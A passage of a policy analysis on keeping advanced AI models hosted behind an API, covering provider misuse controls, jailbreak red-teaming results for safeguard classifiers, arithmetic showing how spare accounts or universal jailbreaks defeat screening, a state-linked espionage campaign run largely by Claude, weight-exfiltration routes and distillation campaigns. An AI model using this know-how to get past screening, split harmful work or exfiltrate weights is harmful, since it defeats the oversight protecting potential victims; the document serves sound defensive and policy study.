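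Reviewing these records later can reveal misuse that a single request does not. For example, an attacker could split the hospital job into a dozen routine programming questions. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across their conversations, which helps to distinguish persistent malicious use from security work that uses the same techniques. Reviewers may also discover a new jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its provider meant it to refuse. The provider can then screen every user's requests for it. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one.

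Finally, the provider can close the user's account, or shut down the whole model if the danger is great enough.

A company that hosts a downloadable model can run nearly all of these checks too, but an attacker can avoid them by choosing another host or renting a few GPUs. Some closed models run on customers' premises, particularly in government. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that the developers of these models cannot always withdraw access. A drafter who wants the seven controls would have to exclude such installations from the definition of API access or write separate rules for them.

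### Different access for different users

Since most of the controls lie outside the weights, a provider can set them differently for different customers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, with all the classifiers in place. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

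When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it restricted the whole model to selected partners at the US government's request. There were about 20 of these organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government names and the government replied with its views. OpenAI expected to add partners within a week and to open the model to everyone within weeks.

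In September, OpenAI initially restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, while planning to offer the model itself widely. It had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers in OpenAI's programme for defenders, as ITPro reported. Fortune (2026) learned that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

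Developers who publish weights can't give different users different levels of access. They can publish a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but Shevlane points out that the smaller versions were worse at most things, including the harmless ones. Graded access is most useful where defenders and attackers want the same ability. A hospital's security team can use the full model to look for flaws in its systems while the public uses a restricted one. The provider, or a government advising it, has to decide who counts as a defender.

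### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order in June 2026 tested how fast a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the launch, to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

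The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. By 12:25 the next morning, Anthropic had turned off Fable and Mythos, including for American users (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to suspend all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

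Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

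The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company made several commitments to the government:

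- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- prompt warning of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is for others to find. The industry had no agreed scale when the June order arrived, so Anthropic and the government had no common way to judge whether the Amazon finding justified a shutdown.

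The episode is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order three days later would have achieved very little. But the power was crude, because an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. By Anthropic's account, the order was a response to abilities that other models on sale already had. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access without notice.

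Allied countries had no say in the order. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who was astonished that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models. Read literally, the order also covered British staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer than most. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still negotiating about the rest. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the government could still turn the company's models off when it saw fit. Under an API-only tier, other countries would depend on over-cap models knowing that these could be turned off.

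### The case against closure

Anthropic's defence in June, that weaker models could do the same thing, is a version of the marginal-risk argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. It reviews research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and finds that in most cases the research did not clearly measure marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the procedure that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that exist without open models, shows what publishing the weights would add, judges how hard that would be to defend against, and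 states the assumptions.

Two years later, the evidence was still limited. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. A government would struggle to prove from published studies that models above the cap in general need an API-only tier.

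The argument is sound for the closed models that downloadable ones have overtaken. It is weaker for the few still ahead, where it depends heavily on the baseline. A provider screens the use of its hosted model and can switch it off, so counting hosted models as existing tools understates what publishing an equally capable model would add. A fairer baseline for a treaty is what people can do with downloadable models and ordinary tools, plus whatever they can get past a host's safeguards. The analyst should also test the open model as an attacker would use it, and the Singapore document accordingly calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning.

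Gomes objects more broadly that restricting weights without a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere. People who lose legitimate access turn to informal channels or to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, and oversight gets worse. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This evidence is indirect, since it shows that people evade chip controls and office software rules, but not that people denied a model's weights end up doing something more dangerous. Gomes also expects more activity to stay where auditors can see it if restriction comes with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. An API-only tier could offer this if people in poorer countries can get and afford the service.

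Gomes prefers instead to let weights circulate and build the controls into chips, which would log large training runs and prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models. Gomes concedes that existing chips would keep running for years with limited or no guarantees. Most current secure computing environments also run on ordinary processors, which are too limited for the largest models. A treaty that took effect soon could not rely on these controls for over-cap models.

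The concern about dependence on a few firms is harder to answer. Gomes cites research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with GPUs, and that the United States and China together have nearly as many GPU-equipped regions as the rest of the world. For countries without such hardware, a small downloadable model may be the only one they can run and adapt themselves. They would keep the models already published. But a compute cap would stop anyone from training a new competing model above it, so customers for over-cap models would have a fixed set of sellers for as long as the cap lasted.

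Shevlane replies that publishing weights distributes less power than people suppose. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but can't control how others use it. Institutions that are already powerful may also benefit most, much as the police benefit most when handcuffs become widely available. This is a fair point about power within a society, but it offers little to a foreign government that wants a model Washington can't switch off. Shevlane's other suggestion, that a neutral body or a regulator should decide who gets access, is more useful here. American practice in 2026 fell well short of that. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called it "a backdoor licensing regime", and they report complaints that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal. OpenAI said that government clearance of customers should not become the long-term default,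 because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners.

Hosting also lets a provider choose who studies its model and how deeply. Independent researchers can retrain a downloaded model and study how it works inside. They can do less with hosted access, but still a fair amount. The Amazon researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it, and academics learned a lot about GPT-3's truthfulness and biases through its API. Shevlane proposes that providers go further and run researchers' analysis code on the private weights, returning only the results, or share snapshots from earlier stages of training. He suggests that governments could require research access to models in wide use.

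Under a rule that only required over-cap models to stay hosted, a provider could serve one to anonymous customers with all screening turned off. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that developers' safeguards vary widely. They vary even within one company. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its strictest classifiers yet, it noted that Opus 4.6, also a closed model, had no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. Commercial pressure can loosen controls as well as tighten them. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve more customers.

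## Testing whether safeguards on a hosted model stop misuse

Developers and governments test the safeguards on hosted models by having people attack them, a practice known as red-teaming. Skilled attackers can still extract harmful answers from well-defended models, but this takes much longer than it used to. The tests cover only outsiders who want harmful help, so they don't show whether safeguards stop customers from querying a model in bulk to train another one, or prevent harm by a developer's own agents.

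### What the tests measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a fixed set that produce a harmful answer. It lets a developer compare two versions of a model quickly. But the result depends on which attacks are in the set. A provider that has trained its safeguards on last year's attacks will do well on a set made up of them, even if newer attacks still work.

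The number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, is a better guide to what a determined person could do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, worry most about universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to many different questions and can't tell when one is wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be little help to the novice.

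A service that refused every request would score perfectly on both measures, so testers also count the harmless requests that safeguards block and measure how much computing power the safeguards use. Both figures affect the provider's business, so they give a fair indication of whether it will leave a safeguard on. Finally, testers measure how long the provider takes to fix a weakness after someone finds it.

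### Anthropic's classifier studies

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product. Anthropic trains its "constitutional" classifiers on many examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues used a prototype to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

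None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave, and none answered more than five in full detail. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too high a rate for a commercial service.

A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, was more practical. The success rate of machine-generated attacks fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74%.

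The 86% depends heavily on which attacks were used. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of people's attempts against the prototype, Claude with only its ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them, and the prototype classifiers cut that to 0.5%. The 14% was low probably because participants had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that many no longer asked for anything dangerous.

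In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try to get past its classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than real misuse because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. On a live service, it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

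*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Participants again had eight questions to answer. In the table, a "serious hole" is an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and a universal jailbreak is one that did so for all eight.

| Design | Attempts | Serious holes | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
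|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, checking requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Version for production use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version takes so little compute because its first check reads internal activity the model already produces while writing. That check sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Anthropic ran the whole system in the background on real traffic for a month, and it would have blocked one request in 2,000.

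The cost savings are well established, but the evidence for better security comes from very few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the better result could be luck. The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, roughly one full-time employee's working year, and forty people at an intelligence service could match that in little more than a week.

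People who join a bounty programme may also not be the strongest attackers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table during the main test, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attackers who get past the classifiers don't always get the model's full capability. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Each question has four possible answers, so 32% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find one that lowers the model's performance less, a concern Cunningham and colleagues share.

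### What outside testers found

Anthropic was testing its own safeguards in these studies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers a government body's tests of several companies' systems. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model with no safeguards would have given.

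However, the effort required had increased a great deal. The institute measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

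Safeguards have improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which presents the institute's work, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company does on its defences.

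This matters for an API-only tier because companies with over-cap models will not all have the same reasons to do that work. A provider whose old model has lost most of its customers to cheaper rivals would be paying to defend a model that earns very little, and a rule that only required the weights to stay closed would let it stop.

Two developments in 2026 cast doubt on the expert-hours figures. In February the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, experts will need fewer hours to find a jailbreak than they did in 2025. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied took six hours. OpenAI updated the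 safeguards several times afterwards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. A regulator should therefore test the service that customers use, and retest it after each important change.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, to 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than Sol at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. These announcements give no figure for expert hours to compare with the six for GPT-5.5. An 8.5% success rate is still high for someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success, unless the provider noticed the failures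 and closed the account first.

There is less evidence on how quickly developers fix weaknesses. In the best-documented case, Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready within the 18 days that the American export order lasted. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response programme and checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier tests. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic invites outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in its live systems. A regulator would learn more from the typical time between discovery and repair than from the existence of either programme.

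A compute treaty would at least leave room for repairs. Training a classifier with 10 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about

6 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for post-training.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Red-teaming measures how hard it is to get a model to answer requests that the provider meant it to refuse. A real attacker may get enough help from requests that look legitimate and that the model is allowed to answer.

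Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had presented itself as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The targets were about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group* reports that the group gained confirmed access to some high-value targets.

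Claude's safety training had failed, and Anthropic noticed the campaign only after the group had done much of the work. But because Claude ran on Anthropic's service, the company could investigate the campaign, disrupt it and warn others. It could have done little of this if the group had been running a downloaded model.

The method kept spreading after it was exposed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, finds the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government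 authority.

Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective stole AI access keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so checking that customer's identity when the account was opened would not have prevented the misuse. In one breach, the same network went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A provider that reviews suspicious accounts after a day or two would be too late to stop a theft that fast, though it may catch the next attack.

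Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. It also reports banning 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Its detection rate can't be calculated because the number of such accounts it missed is unknown.

The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the models these attackers used. This is encouraging, but Fable had been available for less than three months when the period ended, only selected customers could use Mythos, and careful attackers would be the hardest to find.

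### What a long attack does to the odds

Suppose an attack needs ten requests in a row, and each carries a 20% chance that the provider will detect it and suspend the account. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets to the end with probability

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

If a project needs ten successful requests in a row and each has an 80% chance of success, only about 11% of attempts would finish. Mediocre screening can therefore be quite effective against a long project. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant, and conclude that safeguards could cut the help available for long processes by orders of magnitude. At that rate, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer their argument as an illustration, since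 real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult.

Both sums depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which a competent attacker will try to make false. In the table, the average detection rate on the first request stays at 20% while the other conditions change.

| Conditions | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps, one account | 11% |
| Ten steps, three accounts | 56% |
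| Ten steps, five accounts | 87% |
| Ten steps, half the attackers have a universal jailbreak that escapes detection | 50% |
| One answer is enough | 80% |

Spare accounts help so much because an attacker who loses one keeps the answers already obtained and can resume at the same step with another. With three accounts, the attacker can survive two suspensions, so the chance of finishing is

0.8^10 × (1 + 10 × 0.2 + 55 × 0.2^2) ≈ 0.56

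The three terms in the bracket are for zero, one and two suspensions. The numbers 10 and 55 count the ways that one and two suspensions can fall among the steps. If the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person, perhaps from payment details or patterns of use, it can suspend them together and bring the figure back towards 11%.

With a universal jailbreak, an attacker's steps succeed or fail together. In the table's example, half the attackers have one that the provider never notices, while the provider catches the other half 40% of the time at each step. A test of single requests would still measure an average detection rate of 20%. But nearly everyone in the first half finishes and hardly anyone in the second does, so about half of all attempts succeed. A regulator can learn little from an average detection rate without also knowing whether the same attackers keep getting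 through.

Screening works worst when an attacker needs only one answer, because there are no later steps at which to catch them. Suspending the account afterwards doesn't take the answer back. Suspension also comes too late for a longer attack if the provider's reviewers reach it only after it has finished, which could easily happen if the attack takes a few hours.

The 20% figure is invented for the example. A regulator could get a real figure by commissioning disguised attacks on the live service from several accounts and recording how far each attack got before the provider intervened.

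### Where screening helps most

Screening should help most with biological and chemical weapons. Few customers have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent in quantity, so a provider can refuse such requests without turning away many legitimate users. Making a weapon also takes many steps, some of them in a laboratory, which gives reviewers time to spot a pattern. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 comparisons, testers took longest to get past safeguards against biological misuse, where companies had done the most work.

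The line between misuse and legitimate research is not always clear. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. In September 2026, WDBO carried an Associated Press report that Anthropic had tightened its latest models' safeguards to restrict biological research that could also be used to make weapons. These restrictions will also affect legitimate biologists.

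Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Anthropic made a finer distinction for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The security company NeuralTrust reports that any customer may ask the model to find flaws in source code, the text programmers write. Anthropic blocks the same work on compiled programs, the form in which users normally receive software, unless it has vetted and exempted the customer.

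The rule is based on the idea that people checking their own software usually have the source code. It's a sensible rule of thumb, but attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and a hospital checking a program it has bought may have only the compiled version. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that the rule favours companies that release only compiled programs. On one benchmark, the share of cases that triggered the safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measured resistance to attack. That looks like a good change for customers, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because a test of resistance doesn't count harm done through requests that the provider now allows.

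For the same reason, the six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for biological misuse don't represent similar protection. Someone who can pass for a security tester may not need the jailbreak.

A classifier that reads one request at a time has little evidence for identifying fraud or political manipulation, because most people who ask for a persuasive email or a dating profile will use it harmlessly. Anthropic's 2026 cases, for instance, included a network of fake dating apps. A provider can catch this kind of misuse by looking at what an account does over weeks, so logs and investigators matter more here than the classifier.

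### Hosting compared with publication and withdrawal

Hosting an over-cap model with good safeguards is safer than publishing its weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Hosting alone does not guarantee that a model resists misuse better than an open-weight one. The UK AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on some poorly defended hosted models could be broken about as quickly as those on open-weight models. The provider of such a model could still improve the safeguards or suspend an attacker, but only if it monitors how the model is used. An API-only tier should therefore set a minimum standard of screening and response. Otherwise, for some models in the tier, keeping the weights closed will barely hinder attackers.

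Withdrawing a hosted model would stop all misuse through the service, which no safeguard tested so far has done. Withdrawing Claude would have kept GTG-1002 from using it, but how much that would have prevented depends on the next-best model available to the group. If a downloadable model would have worked nearly as well, withdrawal would have deprived Claude's ordinary users of a great deal while hindering the spies only a little.

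The institute argues more modestly that strong safeguards delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. This is a good reason to host a model that helps find software flaws, since defenders can use the model to fix them, but a poor reason to host one that could give a novice the missing piece of a mass-casualty weapon in a single answer. If no downloadable model could supply that answer, a government should withdraw the hosted model, because an attacker needs to get past the screening only once.

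## Keeping the weights and the model's abilities from being copied

An API-only tier works only while nobody outside the approved hosts has the model or a good imitation of it. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once. A competitor can also collect the model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Distillation copies only some of the model's abilities, but it doesn't require a break-in and needs so little computing power that a compute cap may never apply.

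### Theft of the weights

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from the US research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. A company at a given level should withstand attackers in the matching class and every weaker one.

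| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

States have the strongest reasons to steal an over-cap model, since the treaty would forbid them to train one like it. RAND notes that intruders have broken into Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services routinely use state power against domestic targets. Requirements for the top security level are still at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard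 for AI Security* is only a first revision.

Laboratories don't publish where they stand on RAND's scale, as the speaker points out in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. Anthropic uses its own scale, with protection levels called ASL-2 and ASL-3. It put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not a state programme that singled the company out, which corresponds roughly to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework names RAND levels as targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, but naming a target doesn't mean the company has reached it. Until a provider proves otherwise, a regulator should assume that a determined state could steal any model trained above the cap.

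Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, these limits can make copying them much slower. A thief with an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. At one megabyte per second, the same copy would take about 12 days, which gives the company time to notice.

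However, a hosted model has to send data out all day. Suppose a busy service generates a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, or four megabytes a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use all of that traffic would have the terabyte in about three days. With 1% of the traffic, it would take more than nine months. The limit is therefore useful against a network thief if somebody is also watching for odd traffic, but it does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk. RAND notes more generally that a model is hard to isolate if customers must be able to reach it at any hour. Withdrawal has a clear advantage here, even if the owner keeps the weights, because the owner can store them offline.

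Nobody can undo a theft of the weights, and the provider loses every control that hosting gave it. It may not know that the weights were stolen, since most intrusions by skilled groups last for years before anyone discovers them. To run the model, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than $5 per million tokens.

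RAND counts one, arguably two, leaks of a model that was among the best of its time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, one of whom passed the weights on. Confining weights to the provider and a few approved hosts would make that kind of leak less likely, but it would do less against spies. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the restriction would still keep the model from everyone else.

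A compute cap keeps older flagship models close to the frontier for longer, so their weights need protection for longer. If the chance of theft were 2% a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be about 18% (1 − 0.98^10).

### What a distilled model learns

Suppose a developer wants to make its model better at repairing software. It uses a program to write several hundred thousand repair jobs and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It runs the code in the answers and keeps only those that work. Then it fine-tunes its own model, the student, until the student tends to give the same answers. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can train the student to get higher grades.

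In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs without receiving its weights. In the original form, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Customers of a hosted service usually see only the text, as the newsletter writer dianawolftorres explains. A student trained on that text learns less from each answer and needs more answers.

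Many models write out their reasoning before they respond. These transcripts are much more useful for distillation than other text because they show the student model each step toward the answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes the company as calling them the most valuable kind of data for this purpose.

The student learns only what the distiller's questions elicit from the teacher. If the questions are about programming, the student gets better at programming but gains little of the teacher's knowledge of medieval law or virology. A small student also can't store everything a large teacher can. The host's classifiers and account reviews don't cover the student, and the student is unlikely to learn the teacher's refusals, because the distiller is collecting useful answers.

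CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, a downloadable model. A US government testing centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to get round. If Anthropic is right about where those skills came from, anyone can now download skills copied from closed services.

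### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The developers reached Claude through resellers whose networks replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, one of the three developers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

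By September the company was accusing seven developers and reporting larger numbers. The September figures in the table come from its threat report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Report | Period | Exchanges (more than) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | not given | 3.4 million |
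| MiniMax | February | not given | 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | September | June and July | 3.4 million |

The September rows add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had seen. It peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) also reports. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba allegedly used the results to fine-tune three versions of its Qwen models.

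Moonshot's method was harder to spot. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded real requests from its own customers to Claude and presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi models. It sent about 300,000 requests this way in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's accounts, by contrast, averaged about 860 each on the peak day.

### How far to trust the accusations

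Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and it uses them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors. It also says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to named researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic hasn't published the logs.

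OpenAI, a competitor, made a similar claim on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. It said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

The US government had already taken the companies' side on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

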